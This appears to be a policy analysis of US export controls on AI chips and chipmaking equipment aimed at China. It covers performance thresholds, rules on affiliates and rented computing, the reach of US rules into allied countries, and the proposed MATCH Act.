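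The A800 and H800 have the same TPP and density as the A100 and H100, so the 2023 test put them in the upper band too. NVIDIA responded with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2.

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400, where the lower band begins for a chip of its density. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with fewer cores, the units that do the arithmetic. Disabling cores lowers a chip's TPP but not its die size, so its density also falls, in the H20's case to below 3.2. Because link speed no longer counted, NVIDIA could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's speed.

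### Why the H20 exposed a gap

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads data from memory about a fifth faster. Its low arithmetic speed makes it a poor chip for training, which uses each number fetched from memory in many calculations. Running a finished model, known as inference, can use each number in far fewer.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all 70 GB of weights but perform only about two operations with each. An H20, which reads 4,000 GB/s, could produce at most 57 tokens per second, and an H100 at most 48. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 would use only about 8 trillion of the 296 trillion operations it can perform each second on 8-bit numbers.

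The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. On these figures, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so a busy service would get far more from an H100. But this estimate leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to keep reading from memory, so long conversations favour the H20. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer also favour it. These models have spread since late 2024 and made inference a much larger part of AI computing.

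TPP is thus a good guide to a chip's value for training but not for inference. In April 2025, the US government wrote to NVIDIA to impose a licence requirement on the H20. According to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA soon announced plans for another chip for China, the B30, which would use GDDR7, a slower type of memory, instead of high-bandwidth memory.

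### Memory chips and chipmaking machines

BIS had already set a limit for high-bandwidth memory sold separately in December 2024. The limit applies to memory with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package or stack) above 2 GB/s per mm². Del Sozzo and colleagues interpret this to mean that exporters can generally still sell memory built to the older HBM2 standard, while HBM2e and everything newer is restricted.

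The limit on high-bandwidth memory does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. From December 2024 until April 2025, a Chinese chip designer could not freely buy modern high-bandwidth memory to put beside its own processors, but a Chinese data centre could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. This arrangement makes much more sense as a way to slow China's production of AI chips than as a way to limit its AI computing.

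For chipmaking machines, the main dividing line is the type of chip a factory makes. In October 2022 BIS defined three kinds of "advanced-node" chip: processors with non-planar transistors or made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer; working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less; and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. Half-pitch measures how closely a chip's features are packed. A machine can need a licence because BIS has listed it, as with EUV lithography machines and the better DUV ones, or because the exporter knows it will help a Chinese factory make advanced-node chips.

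BIS needs both approaches because many machines can make both old and new types of chip. Listing all of these machines would restrict the legacy factories that the controls were supposed to leave alone, but relying on the exporter's knowledge makes it easy for a customer to mislead the exporter. In December 2024 BIS moved toward listing by adding some "node-agnostic" machines, which factories use for both types. It also added controls related to multi-patterning, in which a factory prints one layer in several passes to get finer detail from a DUV machine.

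Chinese firms have adjusted to the limits too. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the memory maker ChangXin recalculated its chips' features so they fell outside the 2022 definition. BIS later replaced the half-pitch limit for DRAM with measures that include the area of a memory cell.

A customer may not tell a foundry the TPP of the chip it wants made, so BIS gave foundries a rough substitute in 2023. More than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory is a warning sign that the product needs a licence (the H100 has 80 billion). Foundries now also have to presume that certain advanced processors belong in the upper band. The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) left them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects chips from designers whom BIS has not approved or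 authorised.

### The terms for the H200

When the administration decided to allow H200 sales, BIS left the 2023 limits in place and added much higher thresholds. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial. The H200 is well below both, with a TPP of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

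BIS also names AMD's MI325X as an example. By AMD's specifications, that chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the new TPP limit is less than 1% above the chip's TPP. NVIDIA had spent three years designing chips to stay within the government's limits. This time, BIS appears to have based the limits on products that were already on sale. The new test also counts memory bandwidth, which the 2023 test left out.

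Applicants must meet several conditions to get case-by-case review, which does not guarantee a licence. Some of these conditions protect American customers by requiring the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for users in the United States. The foundry condition is hard to check, since nobody can say for certain what a factory would otherwise have made. Foundry capacity may also not be the main constraint on supply, because AI chips use most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only a small part of its advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI's figures.

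There is also a cap on volume. The combined TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed 50% of that of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single model, this means China can receive at most half as many chips as those US customers have. If they have received a million H200s, China can receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total.

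The 50% cap on H200 exports to China limits China's computing power relative to America's more tightly than the figure suggests, because American companies are also buying Blackwell chips, which China can't buy. The cap should become tighter as American companies lose interest in the H200, since the permitted total grows only when American customers buy more H200s. However, a company that had already sold many H200s to American customers could send China a large number at once.

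An independent laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications before export, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country before going to China. This route also makes it easier for the U.S. government to collect its share of the revenue.

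The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons-related use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips over a network. It must also list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company that receives the chips may not share the weights of models trained on them with users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Inspectors can check a building's physical security much more easily than they can establish what a remote user is training or where a copy of the weights has gone.

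### Fixed limits and faster chips

A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips and found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, speed increases about 11-fold in five years. NVIDIA's best chip in 2020, the A100, only just exceeded a TPP of 4,800. Its best in 2025, the B300, has a TPP of about 56,000, though part of the increase comes from using 4-bit numbers.

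The same study compares the B300 with the best chip NVIDIA could sell to China before and after the H200 was permitted. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Measured by TPP per dollar, its advantage falls from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These figures compare individual chips and don't account for how many China can get. They also leave out memory, where the H200 is closer to the frontier. The B300's memory bandwidth is 8,000 GB/s, only 1.7 times the H200's, so permitting the H200 gives up more of the American lead in inference than the TPP figures suggest.

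If current trends continue, the January rule's TPP limit will also fall behind the frontier much faster than its bandwidth limit. Memory bandwidth has doubled about every 3.3 years, while arithmetic speed has grown roughly fivefold in the same time.

BIS can keep its limits fixed and let the gap grow, as Sullivan wanted, or raise them and return to something like the sliding scale. The regulations contain no formula for making this choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That number is fixed, while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act allows updates but does not make them automatic. A formula would make the American limits more predictable for exporters, but Beijing would also know years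 ahead what it could expect to buy.

In 2023, BIS exempted weaker consumer chips to keep its limits from covering more and more of them, but the exemption stops at a fixed TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, already exceeded that with a TPP of about 5,300, and NVIDIA made a slower version for China.

### What the limits suggest about the aim

A targeted restriction should depend on the hardware's strategic capability, and most of these limits do. TPP measures a chip's capacity for the arithmetic used to train AI models, the performance density limit blocks an obvious way to avoid the TPP limit, and the memory limit covers a part that AI chips need. The gaming cards are a small exception, and the notification procedure gives exporters a way to sell them.

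BIS also made some effort to keep ordinary trade open. The 2022 rule had a catch-all clause for other listed products that matched the restricted chips' performance, and exporters complained that it was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply. One commenter warned that smaller firms would over-comply. In 2023 BIS replaced the clause with additions to nine named categories and clarified the performance calculation, which exporters had been doing in different ways. A government seeking decoupling would have had little reason to clarify the rule, because confusion would have furthered that aim.

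The evidence is weaker on whether goods leave the list once they become common. The A100 came out in 2020 and remains in the upper band. Its successors have many times its performance, but large numbers of A100s can still train capable models, so BIS could reasonably argue that the chip keeps its strategic value. That argument will get harder to defend as gaming cards catch up with the A100.

Under a targeted restriction, a buyer should also be able to gain access by giving verifiable assurances. The January rule's conditions on security, remote users and military use allow this, even if inspectors would struggle to verify some of them. Its conditions on American supply do not, because they depend on what other people buy. A Chinese hospital that wanted H200s for cancer research could satisfy every check on its own conduct and still be refused because American customers had not bought enough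 of the chips.

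## How controls follow buyers, places and rented computing

Performance limits determine which chips need a licence for China, but they do little to stop a Chinese company from buying through a subsidiary in Singapore or renting a data centre in Malaysia. BIS has added rules to address these cases, based on who owns the buyer, where the chips will go and who will use them.

### Listing a company and its affiliates

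A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. When the committee adds a company, BIS publishes the company's name, the goods that need a licence, and the policy for judging applications. It does not have to give notice or ask for comments first.

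In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads. Including subsidiaries, the listing covered 13 organisations, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also applied a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule mattered more than the loss of American supplies because neither company had a chip factory. A foundry in Taiwan now needed a US licence to deliver chips that Biren itself had designed.

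BIS listed Huawei in 2019 over charges of evading sanctions, but it listed these two companies for developing advanced computing chips. A company can avoid charges like Huawei's by obeying sanctions, whereas an AI chip designer would have to give up its core work to avoid being listed on the newer ground.

A listing traditionally applied only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had missed or that was created later. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended a listing to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains how to count the shares. Stakes held by several listed owners are added together, so if one owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply to the supplier. The restrictions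 also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, the restrictions apply to both, although the listed company's indirect stake in B is only a quarter.

The rule also covers branches. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* repeats a BIS example in which a listed Chinese company has a sales office in Malaysia. Previously, the restrictions generally did not apply to the office unless BIS listed it too, but under the new rule they do. A large minority stake or shared board members do not trigger the restrictions, but exporters must treat them as a warning sign and investigate. The rule would not have covered Honor, since Huawei sold the whole business. A listed owner could also still avoid the automatic restriction by reducing its stake to 49%.

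The Affiliates Rule applied for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. It was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's commerce ministry likewise extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, citing the latest trade talks.

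BIS expected the first year of suspension to save exporters 245 licence applications. That is a small number for a rule that worried so many companies, but it leaves out exporters who drop a customer because tracing its shareholders is too much trouble, since they never file an application.

### The buyer's headquarters

BIS uses the Entity List to restrict companies one at a time, while its headquarters-based control covers every Chinese company, but only for advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these goods to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including China. The requirement applies to shipments of these goods to any destination outside the United States.

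In January 2025 BIS moved this control, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that system, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. It added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice. A company that supplied a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia in late 2025 may therefore have broken a rule it believed no longer applied.

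### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on which of the three groups a country was in. A country in the middle group could ordinarily import 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Its government could double that by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Buyers could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without the order counting against their country's allowance, so the rule would not have affected most universities and ordinary companies.

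Large cloud companies from the top group of countries could apply for a general authorisation. It required them to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group.

These limits applied even to buyers with no connection to China. They seem aimed more at keeping most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries than at stopping smuggling. However, very large data centres in poorly supervised countries would have given smugglers more chips to divert and Chinese tenants more chips to rent.

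Chip companies and partner governments protested, and BIS never enforced the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency kept some parts, including the worldwide scope of its rule on advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

### Renting after November 2026

The 132-page rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, because BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule and will take comments only afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

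In 2014, BIS confirmed its earlier view that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the new rule narrows this position. Renting a chip still isn't an export, but delivering it to the data centre is, and whether BIS allows the delivery now depends on who will rent the chip.

An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

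"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s, but only about 214 of NVIDIA's newer B300s, which would fill roughly three 72-chip racks.

To see what this allows, suppose that a Chinese company rents 758 H100s and uses them at 40% of their full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they perform

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

At that rate it would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A tenant just under the limit could therefore train smaller models or run a finished model for many users, but could not quickly train a large one. Even 2,000 H800s, at the low end of what DeepSeek reportedly used, have a combined TPP of 31.6 million.

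Splitting the chips between data centres does not avoid the limit if the centres are "linked", meaning they share work and copy data as a single system. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit. The company would struggle to train one model across all ten sites, because the chips could not exchange results fast enough. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each site could handle its own users' requests.

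The control also applies after delivery. If a German tenant moves out and a large Chinese one moves in, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already had such tenants when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deals of this kind are contestable. Operators could reasonably have relied on BIS's published opinions from 2009 and 2014.

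The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent the computing power. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may reach forbidden buyers through permitted ones. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so a Japanese cloud company needs this licence to build in Malaysia but an American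 one does not.

BIS also tightened its rules for factories. A Chinese designer might get advanced chips from a foreign foundry by hiding what they are for or who will receive them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced the presumption, for both foundries and packaging companies, that advanced processors belong in the upper band. According to BIS (2026), the presumption can be overcome if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the packaging company, or if the designer qualifies as "authorised" by meeting set criteria.

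The November rule leaves fewer options for other designers if they or their parent companies are in certain countries. BIS describes these as places where advanced chips need a licence, and they now appear to include Singapore and Malaysia. Even a start-up there with no Chinese owners or customers may need BIS's approval before a foundry will readily make its chips.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

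Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. It plans to rent them to a Beijing AI company's Singapore subsidiary, which will train a language model on them. No company involved is on the Entity List.

Before 19 November 2026, the exporter needed no licence. Malaysia was not a restricted destination, and the buyer was Malaysian, so the headquarters-based control did not apply. The Beijing company was only renting computing power, and BIS did not count renting as an export. If the company's subsidiary had bought the same chips and put them in the same building, the exporter would have needed a licence.

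The exporter now needs a license for two separate reasons: the chips are going to Malaysia, and their combined TPP of 31.6 million exceeds the limit for a Chinese tenant. Small changes to the example would change the result.

| Arrangement in Johor | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to the Chinese company for a language model | No licence | Licence needed because of the country and the tenant |
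| Malaysian operator rents it only 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) | No licence | Licence needed because of the country |
| Malaysian operator rents it 2,000 H100s for a commercial recommender system | No licence | Licence needed because of the country |
| American operator rents it 2,000 H100s for a language model | No licence | Licence needed because of the tenant |
| American operator has no Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report the sale |
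| The Chinese company buys the chips itself | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The American operator has an advantage even with a Chinese tenant, because it can avoid the licence requirement by keeping that tenant below the limit and its Malaysian competitor cannot.

### Is diversion a good enough reason?

BIS calls the control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls" and the risk of diversion in the five countries "unacceptable". It implies, in reply to critics, that nothing narrower would work, and this argument has some merit. The headquarters-based control had been in force for years when Singapore-based Megaspeed reportedly made deals for $12 billion of NVIDIA's products. A company headquartered in Singapore can still pass chips on to China, and checking its ownership will not reveal that. A country-wide licence requirement lets officials examine the buyer before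 the chips arrive.

But the exemption for American companies shows that BIS considers a narrower measure sufficient in some cases. If reporting is enough for an American operator in Malaysia, it might also be enough for a Japanese or Australian one with a clean record. BIS can more easily investigate and fine a company based in the United States, but foreign operators also depend on American chips, so BIS could punish them by cutting off their supply.

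The choice of countries is also open to doubt. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis of the rule and of chip smuggling, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find signs in trade statistics that AI servers reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia. But they believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, which licences for five other countries do little to stop. They also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The limits of export law may explain the inconsistency, since chips that stay in the country are never exported. Having these data centres in the United States also benefits the US government, which can inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia far more easily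 than one in Johor.

### Targeted controls with bloc-like features

The exemption for recommender systems is the best evidence that the November rule is a targeted restriction. Chinese online shops and video apps make money from these systems, so a government trying to separate the two economies would have had little reason to exempt them. The 12-million limit also allows rentals to smaller tenants. Both provisions focus the rule on the capability that BIS says it is worried about.

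The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and the operator usually can't tell which they are doing. The exemption also covers only rented chips, which is odd, because a Chinese retailer that wants to buy chips for its recommender system still needs a licence under the headquarters-based control, though the use is equally harmless. BIS may treat renting differently because an operator can at least cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

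The controls depend on nationality more than a purely targeted policy would require. A Chinese-owned hospital in Germany needs a licence for advanced chips whatever it has done or plans to do. But this control covers only goods that nearly everyone considers strategic, so it is consistent with either decoupling or targeted restriction. The Affiliates Rule covers a much wider range of goods but applies only to companies tied to owners that the US government has already judged to be a threat. None of these rules restricts a company from buying ordinary goods just because it is Chinese-owned. Such a rule would be a much clearer sign of decoupling.

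The treatment of third countries is more worrying. BIS says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Its demand is fairly narrow, that controlled chips should not serve forbidden users, but the threatened import restrictions could damage industries that have nothing to do with chips. Because American companies are exempt from the country licences, a Malaysian bank with no Chinese customers faces more paperwork than an American cloud company in the same country. The rule gives data-centre operators good reasons to prefer American customers and partners to Chinese ones, though it does not order any country to choose a side.

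Washington can also relax its controls on a country. BIS lists an easing for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Case-by-case review gives Chinese tenants some chance of getting permission, perhaps by accepting checks like those BIS requires for H200 sales. The timing of the Affiliates Rule's suspension, by contrast, depended on trade talks, not on anything the affected companies had done to reassure Washington.

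### The first weeks in Southeast Asia

A week after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that NVIDIA had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that NVIDIA would not let them ship servers already on order. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

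The rule allows sales under licence and exempts American buyers. If the halt included American buyers' orders, NVIDIA went further than the rule required. It may have wanted time to sort out the paperwork, since BIS warned that its instructions for reporting exempt sales might change. But the new licence requirement also covers Brazil, which was not among the countries in the report. NVIDIA was under pressure over Megaspeed and facing questions in Congress, so it had its own reasons to be especially careful in Southeast Asia.

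Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators who signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. These operators could apply for a licence instead, so presumably they doubt they would get one or can't wait for a decision. Selling may also require a licence, because the new requirement covers transfers within the five countries. An operator in Johor that sells its chips to another Malaysian company needs one unless the buyer has an American parent.

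## How US controls reach companies in allied countries

The November rule can reach a data centre in Johor because the chips inside it already fall under US export law. ASML and TSMC are harder to reach, because a lithography machine can go from the Netherlands to Shanghai, or a chip from Taiwan, without passing through the United States. The US government therefore treats some foreign goods as American because they have American content or were made with American technology, and it restricts what its own citizens may do abroad. It also presses allied governments to adopt their own controls.

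### A European machine with American parts

The de minimis rule applies US controls to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its price. For most goods going to China, the limit is 25%. Content counts as controlled only if exporting it to China separately would require a US licence.

Suppose a Dutch company sells a chipmaking machine for $50 million. The machine contains $15 million of American parts: a light source worth $9 million, which would need a licence, and $6 million of pumps and cables, which would not. The controlled share is

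$9 million ÷ $50 million = 18%

so the rule does not apply, although American parts account for 30% of the price. If the company then replaces a European sensor with a $4 million American one that needs a licence, the share rises to 26%. The company now needs Washington's permission to sell the machine to China.

A foreign manufacturer can avoid US controls by replacing an American sensor with a European one, so the rule gives manufacturers a reason to buy fewer American parts. BIS can make avoidance much harder by lowering the limit on controlled American content to zero. It did this in October 2023 for certain DUV machines bound for factories that make advanced chips, so that one controlled American part, however cheap, was enough to bring a machine under US controls. The zero limit did not apply if the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine, which gave the Dutch government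 a reason to adopt them.

### A Taiwanese chip made with American tools

The foreign direct product rule applies to foreign-made goods based on the technology used to produce them, not on what they contain. It can cover goods produced directly from US technology or software, and goods made in a factory whose essential equipment was produced that way. The rule dates from 1959 but became a major instrument in 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei without a licence.

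Suppose a Shanghai company designs an AI accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 and orders it from TSMC. The chip contains no American parts, so its US content under the de minimis rule is 0%. But its TPP is above the 4,800 limit, so the direct product rule covers this kind of chip. TSMC's factory etches it with machines built on American technology, and the finished chips are going to China. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send them from Taiwan to Shanghai.

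If the same company orders a simple chip for washing machines, TSMC still uses American tools but needs no licence, because that chip is not on the list. If the customer is Biren, TSMC needs a licence even for the washing-machine chip, because Biren's Entity List entry came with a stricter rule.

Every leading foundry uses American tools, so in practice what the foreign direct product rule covers depends on which goods and buyers BIS lists. Since December 2024 it has covered high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The rule is much harder for a foundry to escape than the de minimis rule, because the foundry would have to replace all its essential American equipment rather than a single component such as a sensor.

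The United States can usually enforce its export controls on foreign companies because a company that ignores them risks losing access to American tools, parts and software. Many governments object that a state has authority only over its own territory and citizens, and that technology has no nationality.

### What Americans may do for Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 BIS also restricted "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, they may not ship or service goods for a Chinese factory, or arrange for someone else to do so, if they know that the goods will help it make advanced-node chips. The restriction applies even to goods that are otherwise outside US law, such as a machine with no American parts or technology.

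A year later BIS exempted people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in many partner countries. An American engineer at ASML can therefore repair a Dutch machine in China if the other rules permit it, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese toolmaker. Since then, the restriction has mainly deprived Chinese companies of American expertise, while allied governments decide what their own companies' engineers may service.

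### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September with rules that covered ASML's newer DUV immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water to make the pattern finer. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

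Neither set of rules names China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Dutch rules were meant to keep Dutch technology from organisations that would "use the technology against us" (DutchNews.nl, 2023). BIS gave a similar military reason in 2022. But DutchNews.nl also reported that both countries agreed to limit exports after pressure from the Biden administration, which wanted to go further and stop all exports to six large Chinese chip factories.

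The October 2023 change to the de minimis rule then let BIS block sales of two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, that the Dutch rules had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* describes the result as the same rules with a different regulator. Beijing blamed American pressure, according to Reuters' *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls on ASML*. Taking over the licensing still benefited the Dutch because officials in The Hague could now judge each sale themselves. Techzine notes that earlier Dutch departures from US policy had affected only ASML's freedom to maintain and repair machines in China.

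BIS turned this arrangement into a general policy in December 2024. It extended the direct product rule to much more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, because it reasoned that they could control the equipment themselves. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Israel. A Korean toolmaker can therefore need an American licence for a sale that would be subject only to Dutch controls if a Dutch competitor made it.

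Allied governments have narrower powers than the US government. EU countries share a list of dual-use goods that mostly follows the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The group agrees its lists by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. An EU country can restrict other goods on its own for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did. But EU rules on technical assistance mainly concern military uses and weapons of mass destruction, so it is legally harder to stop an engineer from repairing a machine than to block the machine's export. The EU also has no equivalent of the US direct product rule.

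The EU has some means of resisting American rules, such as its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain US sanctions laws. The European Commission could propose adding other US laws to its scope. The statute had little effect when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018. Many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

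### South Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian. The October 2022 rules could have cut these factories off from new American equipment, but BIS almost immediately gave both companies permission to keep receiving it for a year. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which can receive approved goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

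BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. It then approved annual licences for 2026. South Korea kept its factories in China, but now has to seek Washington's approval each year.

The exception would make sense if Washington is worried about who controls the technology, or if it does not want to ruin an ally's biggest companies. It is hard to explain if the aim is to separate China's economy from everyone else's, because the factories employ Chinese workers and supply Chinese customers.

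### CoCom and its limits as a model

The usual precedent for allied export controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which operated from 1950 to 1994. It had 17 members by the end, including Japan and most of NATO. The members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and each country enforced the lists under its own law. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block an addition to the lists or an exception to them.

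Today's arrangement reverses that order, since Washington wrote its list in 2022 and then asked its allies to match it. The allies also have far more trade to lose. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for Western industry, whereas Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). CoCom's members also broadly agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat to them, while European governments are much less united about China.

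CoCom's members were divided about China even during the Cold War. From 1952 they denied China more goods than they denied the Soviet Union, until Britain abandoned the stricter list in 1957 because it wanted the trade.

CoCom also did not stop Washington from acting alone. In 1982 President Reagan extended US controls to European companies that were using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure after about five months. American pressure worked better in 1987, after Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway were found to have sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan tightened its export law, and Congress punished both companies. Washington had a stronger case this time because the companies had broken rules that their own governments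 had agreed to.

### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, and ten cosponsors from both parties introduced a bill that would set a deadline for allied co-operation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would direct US officials to ask allied governments to ban key chipmaking equipment from going almost anywhere in China and to bar companies from supplying or servicing certain factories at all.

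The countrywide ban covers equipment that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. As introduced, the bill listed DUV immersion machines of any precision, along with tools for cobalt deposition, cryogenic etching and making the vertical connections through stacked chips such as high-bandwidth memory. An amendment later removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

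This test depends on how hard it is for China to replace a tool, not on which chips a factory makes with it. It also covers immersion machines for legacy factories, such as those that make 28-nanometre chips for cars. Dutch officials can approve a machine for such a factory under the present system, but the bill calls for refusal.

The ban on supplying factories applies to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, Chinese plants that make advanced-node chips, and plants connected with SMIC, ChangXin, Yangtze Memory, Huawei or Hua Hong. Hua Hong mostly makes older chips. For all these plants, the ban covers every item that US law can reach, with a de minimis limit of zero. Read literally, it covers anything containing a chip that American technology presumably helped to make, including office printers.

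The definition also covers plants whose owners have joint ventures or research agreements with the listed companies, and this part does not require the plant to be in China. If a European chipmaker developed a product with Hua Hong, the definition could cover the chipmaker's own factory in Europe. Regulators would probably interpret the definition more narrowly, though the wording does not require them to.

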